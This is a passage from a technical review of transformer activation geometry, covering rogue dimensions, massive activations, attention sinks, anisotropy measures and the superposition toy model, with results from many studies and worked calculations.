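They compared cosine similarities between words with human ratings from four datasets, representing each word by its average activation over at least 200 sentences. Standardization improved the agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions in those layers have exceptionally high variance, which subtracting the mean does not change.

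After standardization, the later layers agreed with human ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better. Earlier studies had found that, without standardization, this agreement collapses in the last layers, and some researchers concluded that these layers specialise in the training task and lose general information about words. The information was still there, but the rogue dimensions had obscured it. The values of these dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. This dependence may partly reflect the extreme values that models give to a few single tokens, which researchers later studied separately. Standardization helps here because position and punctuation are irrelevant to the comparison. If a rogue dimension encoded the property of interest, shrinking it could make the results worse.

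The problem persists in newer models. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models with up to seven billion parameters. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by an average of 0.055, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. The most successful alternatives compare the ranks of coordinates or otherwise limit the influence of large values. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance, but Parupudi notes that this also removes anything else those directions contain.

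### Whether models need these coordinates

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that BERT does not work properly without its rogue dimensions, even though they get in the way of comparisons. They looked for coordinates where both γᵢ and βᵢ in a layer's final normalisation step were unusually large or small across many layers, and found two in their version of BERT, 308 and 381. They then set a coordinate's γᵢ and βᵢ to zero in all 12 layers, which forces that coordinate to zero in every layer's output.

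Disabling the same two coordinates throughout BERT changed only 48 of its 110 million parameters but raised its loss from 2.30 to 4.53. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling random coordinates instead had almost no effect. BERT models already fine-tuned for particular tasks also got worse, with the score on a sentence similarity task falling by 44 points from 88.8. Zeroing the same number of BERT's largest scales or biases, wherever they occurred, did less harm than disabling the two coordinates, so the size of the parameters alone doesn't explain the damage.

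Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had very little effect on the models' predictions. They tested this by setting one coordinate to zero in one layer at a time, in the last four layers, and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's share of the mean cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller.

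One reason these results conflict less than they seem to is that the studies disabled coordinates in different numbers of layers. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled BERT's two coordinates in the last layer only, which barely disrupted the model, and the loss grew as they included more layers. In XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel saw a negligible effect in the final layer, while Kovaleva and colleagues raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two coordinates in all layers.

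The second is that they used different standards of comparison. Kovaleva and colleagues asked whether removing a coordinate does more damage than removing a random one. Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether a coordinate's influence is proportional to its share of the mean cosine. A coordinate with 20 times the average influence would be very important by the first standard but would have less than 3% of the total influence of 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel also note that removing rogue dimensions often changes predictions more than removing other dimensions.

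Severe damage from setting a coordinate to zero doesn't prove that the coordinate carries important information, because the change also disturbs all the others. Layer normalisation divides an activation by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If one of 768 coordinates is 180 and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.77, the divisor is about 6.5. Setting the large value to zero reduces the divisor to 0.77, which makes the other normalised values more than eight times as large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the same coupling, in which a small error in one rogue dimension perturbs every coordinate at the next step through normalisation. Replacing the value with its average instead of zero would help to separate the effect of lost information from that of rescaling, but both 2021 studies used zero.

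Other results suggest that models need little of the information these coordinates hold. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two coordinates before fine-tuning instead of afterwards, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points on each task. Luo and colleagues zeroed the coordinates only after the model had finished its computation, then trained simple classifiers on the resulting vectors. Accuracy fell by at most half a point. The pre-trained weights evidently depend on the large values, but other coordinates can supply most of the information these tasks need.

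### Token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs. Removing coordinates 308 and 381 lowered average accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The size of a token's values in these coordinates also correlated with how common the token was in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for 381.

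To test whether frequency is a cause, they trained a smaller BERT in three ways and removed the most damaging rogue dimension from each model:

- With a separator token after every sentence, removal lowered accuracy on MNLI from 79.6% to 66.9%.
- With about a tenth as many separators, it fell from 79.2% to 47.4%.
- With separators after every sentence but many common words replaced by random rare ones, it fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

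The third result supports the frequency explanation, although Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference could be because that model was worse to begin with. The second result fits poorly with their view that the separator's high frequency is part of the cause, since making the separator rarer should have weakened the effect. They suggest that this model relied more heavily on its rogue dimension because it had only one.

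They found no such coordinates in a protein model or an audio model, and attributed this to the models' small vocabularies. But they found two in an image transformer, where removing both lowered accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. This model reads patches of images and has no vocabulary, so a skewed distribution of words can't be the only cause. Puccetti and colleagues allow that position may also play a part, because the damage associated with BERT's two rogue dimensions occurs at different depths.

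### Task information in a single coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, challenged the idea that rogue dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then predicted each answer using only whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold.

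In GPT-2, this worked almost as well as the full model, with average accuracy falling from 81.9% to 79.7%. In Pythia-410M, accuracy did not fall at all on one task, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Average accuracy fell much further in BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. But even in BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance alone nearly matched the full model on the question-answering test.

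The rogue dimensions from pre-training were still there after fine-tuning, so they seem to be convenient places for a model to encode a new distinction. But the experiment provides little evidence about what they encoded before fine-tuning. A task with two answers requires only one number, and fine-tuning tends to make that number easy to read. A threshold can show that a coordinate contains the answer, but not that the model's own classifier uses it. The results are therefore compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's, which concern the word predictions of models that had not been fine-tuned, but they do refute any general claim that rogue dimensions contain only position and punctuation.

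### A constant push towards frequent tokens

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the most specific account of what rogue dimensions do, though only for the last layer. They studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and looked for coordinates that have extreme values on at least half of the inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand coordinates. Most were not rogue dimensions in earlier layers.

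The last layer is easier to interpret because its activation h directly determines the score of each possible next token w, which is h · v_w. If one coordinate of h has nearly the same large value for any text, it adds nearly the same amount to the score of w every time. Rogue dimensions can therefore give each token a fixed bonus or penalty. Favouring frequent tokens makes sense, since "the" and "a" alone made up 7.5% of the correct answers in this study.

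The evidence fits this account in five of the eight models. Setting 36 rogue dimensions to zero in Pythia-12B lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while setting 36 random coordinates to zero changed it by no more than 0.1 points. Without the rogue dimensions, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the rogue dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

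Macocco and colleagues found that the rogue dimensions raise the scores of frequent words even when Pythia predicts a rare one. In contexts where Pythia predicted "States", these dimensions raised the score of "the" by about as much as when "the" was the right answer. Pythia still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates together outweighed them.

The other three models behaved differently, so extreme values in the last layer don't have the same function in every model. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B have the fewest rogue dimensions and the most extreme values, but removing those dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. This resembles what Timkey and van Schijndel found in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing them from StableLM-12B lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens rather than more.

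There is also an apparent contradiction with BERT, which predicts frequent tokens more often without its rogue dimensions, according to Puccetti and colleagues. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and in how the coordinates were identified. The number of layers changed may also matter. Removing a few last-layer coordinates takes away the final boost to frequent tokens, while zeroing them in every layer of BERT damages the whole computation, and a model that can no longer use the context may well fall back on common words.

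### How much variance rogue dimensions hold

A fixed bonus for frequent tokens costs a model little room, since it adds only a constant offset. A rogue dimension with high variance is different, because it lowers the participation ratio. If one coordinate holds a share p of the total variance, then

participation ratio ≤ 1 / p²

regardless of how many dimensions the model has or how evenly the rest of the variance is spread.

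*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after subtracting the mean, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. A 9% share limits the participation ratio to at most 123, and a 17% share limits it to 35. A 1% share limits it to 10,000, which doesn't constrain most models. So a single coordinate is enough to make the participation ratio low in some models, but a low ratio in others must have another cause.

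The largest activation values differ greatly between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance there, while it took hundreds in the other models. Because the reported values are the highest on any token, some of this concentration may come from a few unusual tokens rather than from coordinates that are large throughout the text.

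## Extreme values on a few tokens, and attention sinks (2022 onward)

Rogue dimensions became a practical problem when engineers tried to run large language models in less memory. One way to save memory is to store each number in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. The software has to choose a scale that covers the largest value, so a single extreme value leaves few levels for the rest. If the largest value is 60, neighbouring levels are about 0.47 apart, and everything between −1 and 1 rounds to one of five levels.

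Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, linked the problem to coordinates whose magnitude exceeds 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens, which they called outlier features. They processed these coordinates separately, at higher precision. In large models, an outlier feature appeared either in most layers or in none. They checked models trained with three different software frameworks, so a bug is an unlikely cause. They chose their thresholds so that their smallest model would have just one outlier feature, so the low count in that model largely reflects this choice.

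These outlier features are the same as rogue dimensions, because they are large across many tokens. Other researchers then found values hundreds of times larger that occur on only a few tokens and are closely connected to attention.

### Attention sinks

The softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to 1, so the head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) found that models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and called these tokens attention sinks.

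Sinks matter in long conversations, where a program can keep only the most recent tokens to limit memory use. The model becomes inaccurate once the initial tokens are gone, but keeping a few of them makes it stable again. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with the same extra token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the extra token as a sink, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

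A sink lets a head add very little to the residual stream. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to, so the output is small if, for example, the sink's vector is close to zero and receives 95% of the weight. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes sinks in middle layers as approximate "no-ops" for this reason.

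### Massive activations as constants

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that sink tokens carry extreme values in the residual stream. The paper defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence are massive activations. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Llama-2-13B has massive activations only on the first token, and Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words such as "and" and "of".

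These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity became infinite and its average accuracy on a set of tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they used the activations' average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. So the model's performance depends on these values being present, but hardly at all on their variation. Studies of BERT's rogue dimensions had only set them to zero, so they couldn't separate the effect of the values' presence from that of their variation.

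Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, constants that a network adds regardless of its input. When they gave the attention blocks extra learned vectors to serve as explicit biases, the models they trained did not develop massive activations.

Massive activations and rogue dimensions usually occur in different coordinates. Using the definition from *LLM.int8()*, the same study found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations. The two also affect measurements differently. A rogue dimension with a large constant value raises the cosine between every pair of tokens but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A massive activation on one token in 1,000 affects only 0.2% of pairs, so it hardly changes the mean cosine, but it can dominate the covariance.

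Spikes are still common in newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that 20 of 24 checkpoints (released sets of weights) met the 2024 definition. Peak values ranged from the hundreds in Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a peak of 7,968 but did not meet the definition, because that was only about 570 times the median for the same token.

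### How a spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the most detailed account of where these values come from. In Llama-2-7B, they trace them to the feedforward block of layer 2, the layer where the 2024 study had seen them appear. This block takes a normalised activation h and computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

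where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens that develop spikes, SiLU has little effect, so the block in effect multiplies two linear functions of h. Each coordinate of the output is then a quadratic function of h. In the coordinates with spikes, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of that function:

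output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Normalisation gives h a length of √d, so (s · h)² equals d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. If h points in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages λₖ. For a token whose h points exactly along s, the output is d · λₖ, which is 4,096 times as large in this model. The spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

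The first token points along s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, and training can shape this transformation to turn almost any token towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can also spike because they attend mostly to themselves in many heads of the early layers.

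The spike then stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, because the values that later blocks add to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Before each block, normalisation rescales the token's activation. With spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, the activation has a length of about 2,970. Scaling it to length √4,096 = 64 turns the spikes into 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was, and attention heads can learn to treat this vector as a sink. Near the end of Llama-2-7B, the feedforward block of layer 31 adds values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the spike.

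Other studies support parts of this account. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the spike to one early layer, but find that the normalisation step before the feedforward block contributes too. In Qwen3-4B, this step's learned scales give more weight to the coordinates where the first token's values are already large. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the spike appears. This would agree with the earlier account if s lay mostly along that coordinate.

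The location of spikes in hybrid models suggests that the spikes play a role in attention. These models use ordinary attention in only some layers and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the others. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that spikes peak just before the ordinary attention layers. When they trained small models with an ordinary attention layer at different depths, the spike moved with it. When ordinary attention layers were more frequent, the separate spikes merged into the long plateau seen in standard transformers.

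### Suppressing spikes and sinks separately

Spikes and sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but a model can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Selected results follow. Lower perplexity is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

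| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Each head's output scaled by a gate that depends on the activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
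| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalisation nearly eliminated the spikes while most of the sinks remained, so sinks don't require spikes. In the last row, there are far fewer sinks, but the largest value is ten times higher. None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites another example from 2024, in which a modified softmax removed the sinks but left the spikes.

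The experiment with gates suggests that heads use sinks to discard attention. A gate lets a head reduce its own output directly, so the head no longer needs a sink. Training positions also affect sinks, which fits the view of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens.

The quadratic amplifier is also an efficient way to make spikes, but models can form them without it. The largest value still reached 688 with linear feedforward blocks, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks. These models built up their spikes gradually over several layers.

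### Spikes in a protected channel

Vemula reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that spikes are hard to design away and probably serve a function. The experiment tested the idea that spikes arise because the residual stream has two jobs, holding intermediate results and holding the final answer. Vemula split the stream in two. Blocks could freely write to and erase from a scratch stream D. A protected stream C could only accumulate content, and by the end of training the model read its predictions from C alone:

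C after the block = C before the block + c · P(D)

Here c is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned transformation.

An outlier appeared in C in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, though C should have stayed free of outliers if the two jobs were the cause. In the larger model, the most prominent coordinate of C was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. When Vemula strengthened the penalty on writing to C, this ratio rose to 4.7.

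The results conflict much less than the conclusions. Vemula's model still normalises the input to each block and uses softmax attention, the two conditions that make spikes useful according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Their account therefore predicts a spike in D. By the formula above, C is a sum of transformed copies of D, and P starts training as the identity, which passes D through unchanged. The outlier in C was also in the same coordinate as the one in D. C may therefore have inherited the outlier from D, rather than rebuilt it because the model needed it there.

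Vemula's standard model is also a weak example of massive activations. Its most prominent coordinate was 1.01 times as large on the first token as on the average token, which makes it a rogue dimension. A version that normalised queries and keys had about the same perplexity but a much smaller outlier, which was not concentrated on the first token. That agrees with the larger study. Vemula trained each model only once and acknowledges that the models are far smaller than those with the most extreme values.

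A trained model can depend heavily on its spikes even if a differently designed model would not need them. When Su and colleagues deleted four values before each ordinary attention layer in hybrid models, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64%. Weakening sinks more gently can help slightly. Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that had large learned scales in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

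### How one token can hide the others

If one of 1,000 tokens has an activation of length 100 and the rest have activations of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000 + 999 = 10,999, and the one long activation accounts for 91% of that. If all the activations are also perpendicular to one another, so that the other 999 are as spread out as they can be, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.5, without subtracting the mean. Removing the one token raises both to 999.

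Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset but doesn't solve this problem. The long activation shifts the mean by only a thousandth of its own length, so it still accounts for 91% of the variance after the subtraction. Combining many texts doesn't help either, because each has its own first token. If every text has 1,000 tokens, the proportion of long activations stays the same, and they all point in nearly the same direction.

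Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and c = M/R. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

share of the squared length along the top direction ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

The top direction is by definition the one along which the activations have the greatest total squared length. It therefore captures at least as much as the first token's direction, which captures all of M and a share α of R. In the example, c is 10.01 and α is 0, so the top direction captures at least 91% of the total squared length.

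They used the theorem to explain compression valleys. The entropy of the activations' squared lengths along their principal directions often falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank, calculated without subtracting the mean. Low values seem to show that a model squeezes its information into very few dimensions in its middle layers.

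In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the entropy dropped in the same layers where the first token's activation became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. The two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theorem's limit on the entropy almost matched the measured value, so the drop there comes almost entirely from one token's length. The entropy recovers late in the model because the other tokens' activations grow until the first token's is less than ten times as long. Among 1,000 tokens, one whose activation is ten times as long as the others' supplies only 9% of the total squared length.

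To test whether the spike causes the valley, they removed the output of the first feedforward block for the first token of Llama-3-8B. The first token's activation then stayed within twice the length of the others, the sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper calls these values both normalised entropy and bits. For 100 tokens, a value of 0.5 means an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, but 10 if it is normalised.

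Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the compression is useful, because simple classifiers trained on the activations work best in the middle half of a model's layers. But the theorem holds however widely the other tokens' activations are spread, so low entropy doesn't show that those activations are compressed. If anything, the classifiers' success is evidence that the middle layers still hold plenty of information that the entropy doesn't reflect.

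### Leaving out the first token

The tokens with spikes carry almost no information about the text, so for superposition, the spread of activations should be measured without them. Leaving these tokens out of the measurement keeps the model as it is, whereas removing the spike from Llama-3-8B also removes its attention sinks, which changes what every other token receives through attention.

Excluding only the first token is often not enough. In the 1,000-token example, a full stop with an activation of length 100 would have the same effect. Llama-2-7B has such tokens, and Mixtral has more. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks in some models that span several tokens and differ fundamentally from those at the start of a text. Excluding tokens by activation length is safer than excluding them by position. Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic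 dimension are less affected, because a token with a spike is only one point among a thousand.

Some anisotropy remains after this correction. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) measured activations in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 from position 16 of each text onward. From layer 2 to layer 28, the mean activation vector was 0.33 to 0.44 times as long as a typical activation. If all the activations had similar lengths, this would mean an average cosine of about 0.11 to 0.19, close to the 0.2 that Schulte and Rügamer found in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the offset may come from spikes, because Phi-2 also has them on punctuation and some common words.

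Tuomi presents evidence that this shared direction helps keep most units in Phi-2's feedforward blocks inactive most of the time. It works much like a threshold that an input has to overcome. At layer 10, about 1% of units were strongly active on normal text. Removing the shared direction from the layer's input raised this to nearly 10%, while removing an equal length along a random direction added only 0.15 percentage points.

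### Why the same coordinates

Rotating the activations changes neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank, so both are the same whether a spike lies in one coordinate or is spread across thousands. Still, it is surprising that spikes occur in a few fixed coordinates, because the weights that read from and write to the residual stream could absorb any rotation. The largest coordinate in Llama-2-7B's spikes is 86% of the vector's length, compared with about 6% for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

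The mechanism that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe doesn't explain why the extreme values are confined to a few coordinates. It requires a long vector that always points the same way, and a vector spread over all 4,096 coordinates would work equally well. Apart from its learned scales, the normalisation step in Llama only changes a vector's length, so it treats all directions alike.

The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, doesn't treat them alike. Most language models use Adam or a close variant, which changes each weight wᵢ by

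−η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

where η is a step size, mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient, and vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient. The division gives weights with small gradients almost the same step as weights with large ones. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.01). Ordinary gradient descent would change almost only the first weight, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we turned the coordinate axes by 45° first, the gradient would be about (0.71, 0.70), and Adam's equal steps along the new axes would add up to a step along the original first axis. The same gradient therefore leads to different training depending on the choice of coordinates.

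Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined this explanation in 2023, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision, and provisionally concluded that the cause was Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kovaleva and colleagues, who tied BERT's rogue dimensions to unusual scales and biases in layer normalisation. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, early transformers normalised each block's output, whereas current ones normalise its input. In BERT, the learned scales and biases therefore act on the residual stream itself.

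Sun, Canziani and colleagues mention OrthoAdam, a 2024 variant that applies Adam's rule to rotated gradients so that it no longer favours the model's own coordinates. Their own experiments with Adam varied only how quickly old gradients fade from vᵢ. The largest value ranged from 1,855 to 3,818, but every version still scaled each coordinate separately, so the experiments don't test whether that scaling is the cause.

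Their other results do show that preferred coordinates are not enough to produce huge values. When they replaced normalisation with a function applied to each coordinate separately, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 153, even though such a function builds a preference for individual coordinates into the model. Adam may explain why the huge values appear in particular coordinates, but their size depends on how the model normalises its activations.

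## What superposition predicts about the shape of activations (2022 onward)

Excluding the tokens with spikes and subtracting the shared offset gives a fairer measure of how activations spread, but superposition alone doesn't predict how even that spread should be. Superposition is a claim about feature directions, and the spread also depends on how often features are active, how strong they are and whether they occur together.

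### The toy model

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 is a small network that squeezes a long list of numbers through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild the list. Each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here f is the list of n strengths, h has only d coordinates (fewer than n), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, so h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, the same sum of directions that the linear account uses for activations. Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimise

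loss = average of Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best solution gives perpendicular directions to the d most important features and ignores the rest. With it, two features can share a single dimension. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, then h = f₁ − f₂, and ReLU(h) recovers f₁ while ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, as long as the two are never active together. If both have strength 1, h is 0 and both are lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that as the two features become sparser, the share of their variance that a ReLU readout recovers approaches 100%, while the best linear readout stays at 50%.

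The loss shows the same trade-off for larger networks. When just one feature is active, with strength 1, the loss averages over features to something proportional to

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)², the second sum over pairs i ≠ j

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents more features. The second part measures interference and is zero wherever wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ is negative. Directions that point away from each other therefore add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive overlaps too. When features are very sparse, two are seldom active at once, so the case of a single active feature dominates the loss.

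Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance, with two dimensions in which to represent them. When the features were always active, the network represented two of them, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the gain can be in a closely related network, which has no bias and uses an odd power, such as a cube, instead of the ReLU. If each feature is active with probability p, perpendicular directions reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd compared with a network that always outputs zero, and so does any linear network. With the cube, superposition can achieve a reduction proportional to pd³, provided there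 are more than d³ features and p is no more than about 1/d³. At d = 10, that reduction is a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors that the proof does not determine.

### Regular shapes and what distorts them

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 independent, equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions. The feature directions formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, often in subspaces perpendicular to one another.

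A regular shape of this kind is a tight frame, which means that Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. If the features are also independent and equally variable, the activations have the same variance in every direction of the subspace. The directions of a regular pentagon or tetrahedron add up to zero, so the average activation is zero. In its simplest form, the toy model therefore predicts a mean cosine near 0 and a participation ratio close to d, both far from what we see in real activations. The predicted participation ratio can be a little below d if pentagons (2.5 features per dimension) occur alongside triangles (1.5).

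But Elhage and colleagues did not expect real features to be so uniform. They wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably due in part to the toy model. They said they were far from a full theory of features that differ in frequency or importance, or that occur together. Their experiments show some of the distortions these differences cause. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

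When features were always active together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With two groups of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between groups. When space was tighter still, two correlated features merged into one direction, their principal component. In a test with three correlated pairs, all six features kept separate directions when they were active less than about 5% of the time. They merged pair by pair as they became more common, and above about 50% the solution matched ordinary principal component analysis. A single network can therefore contain both superposition and the low-rank structure that people often contrast with it.

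### The mean and covariance of a sum of features

For an activation h = Σ fᵢwᵢ with fixed directions, the mean and covariance are

mean = Σ E[fᵢ] wᵢ

covariance = Σ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) wᵢwⱼᵀ, over all i and j

where E[fᵢ] is the average strength of feature i. If the features are independent, all the terms with i ≠ j vanish and the covariance becomes

covariance = Σ Var(fᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ

A feature that always has the same strength shifts the mean of the activations without changing their covariance, while a feature whose strength varies adds variance along its own direction.

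The formula also shows that the covariance, however flat or steep its spectrum, is not evidence for or against superposition. Any covariance matrix could come from just d independent features placed along the principal directions, or from many more features that overlap.

The calculations below apply these formulas to an invented cloud of activations. It has 10,000 features, each with a random direction of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Each feature has strength 1 when active and is independently active with probability 0.005, so about 50 are active at a time.

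### What raises the mean cosine

Random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths of vectors along them approximately add. The squared length of the mean activation is about 10,000 × 0.005² = 0.25, while that of a typical activation is about 50. The mean cosine similarity between activations is roughly the ratio of the two, or 0.005.

One more feature that is always on, with strength 20, adds 400 to both numbers and raises the mean cosine to 400.25/450, or 0.89. The other 10,000 features are still as easy to read, because a later layer can subtract the constant. A strength of 3.5 would be enough to produce the mean cosine of 0.2 that Schulte and Rügamer found in Llama-3.1-8B, and 14 would be enough for the 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.

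Anisotropy also doesn't require any feature to be active on every token. If we instead add 100 features that are each active on half of all tokens, the squared length of the mean activation rises by 25, and the average squared length of the activations rises by 50. The mean cosine becomes 25.25/100, or about 0.25. Properties such as "the text is in English" or "this token continues a word" could plausibly be this common.

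### How uneven features lower the participation ratio

Let vᵢ be the variance of feature i. The eigenvalues of the covariance add up to Σvᵢ, and their squares add up to

Σ vᵢvⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², over all i and j

The terms with i = j contribute Σvᵢ². In the others, the squared cosine between random directions averages 1/d, so together they contribute about (Σvᵢ)²/d. Dividing by (Σvᵢ)² gives

1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n*, where n* = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²

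The number n* is the participation ratio of the features' variances. It equals the number of features if they all vary equally, and can be far smaller if a few vary much more than the rest.

With equal variances, n* is 10,000 and the participation ratio is about 909 out of a possible 1,000. If the same 10,000 features point in the same directions but the variance of feature i is proportional to 1/i, n* drops to 58 and the participation ratio to about 55.

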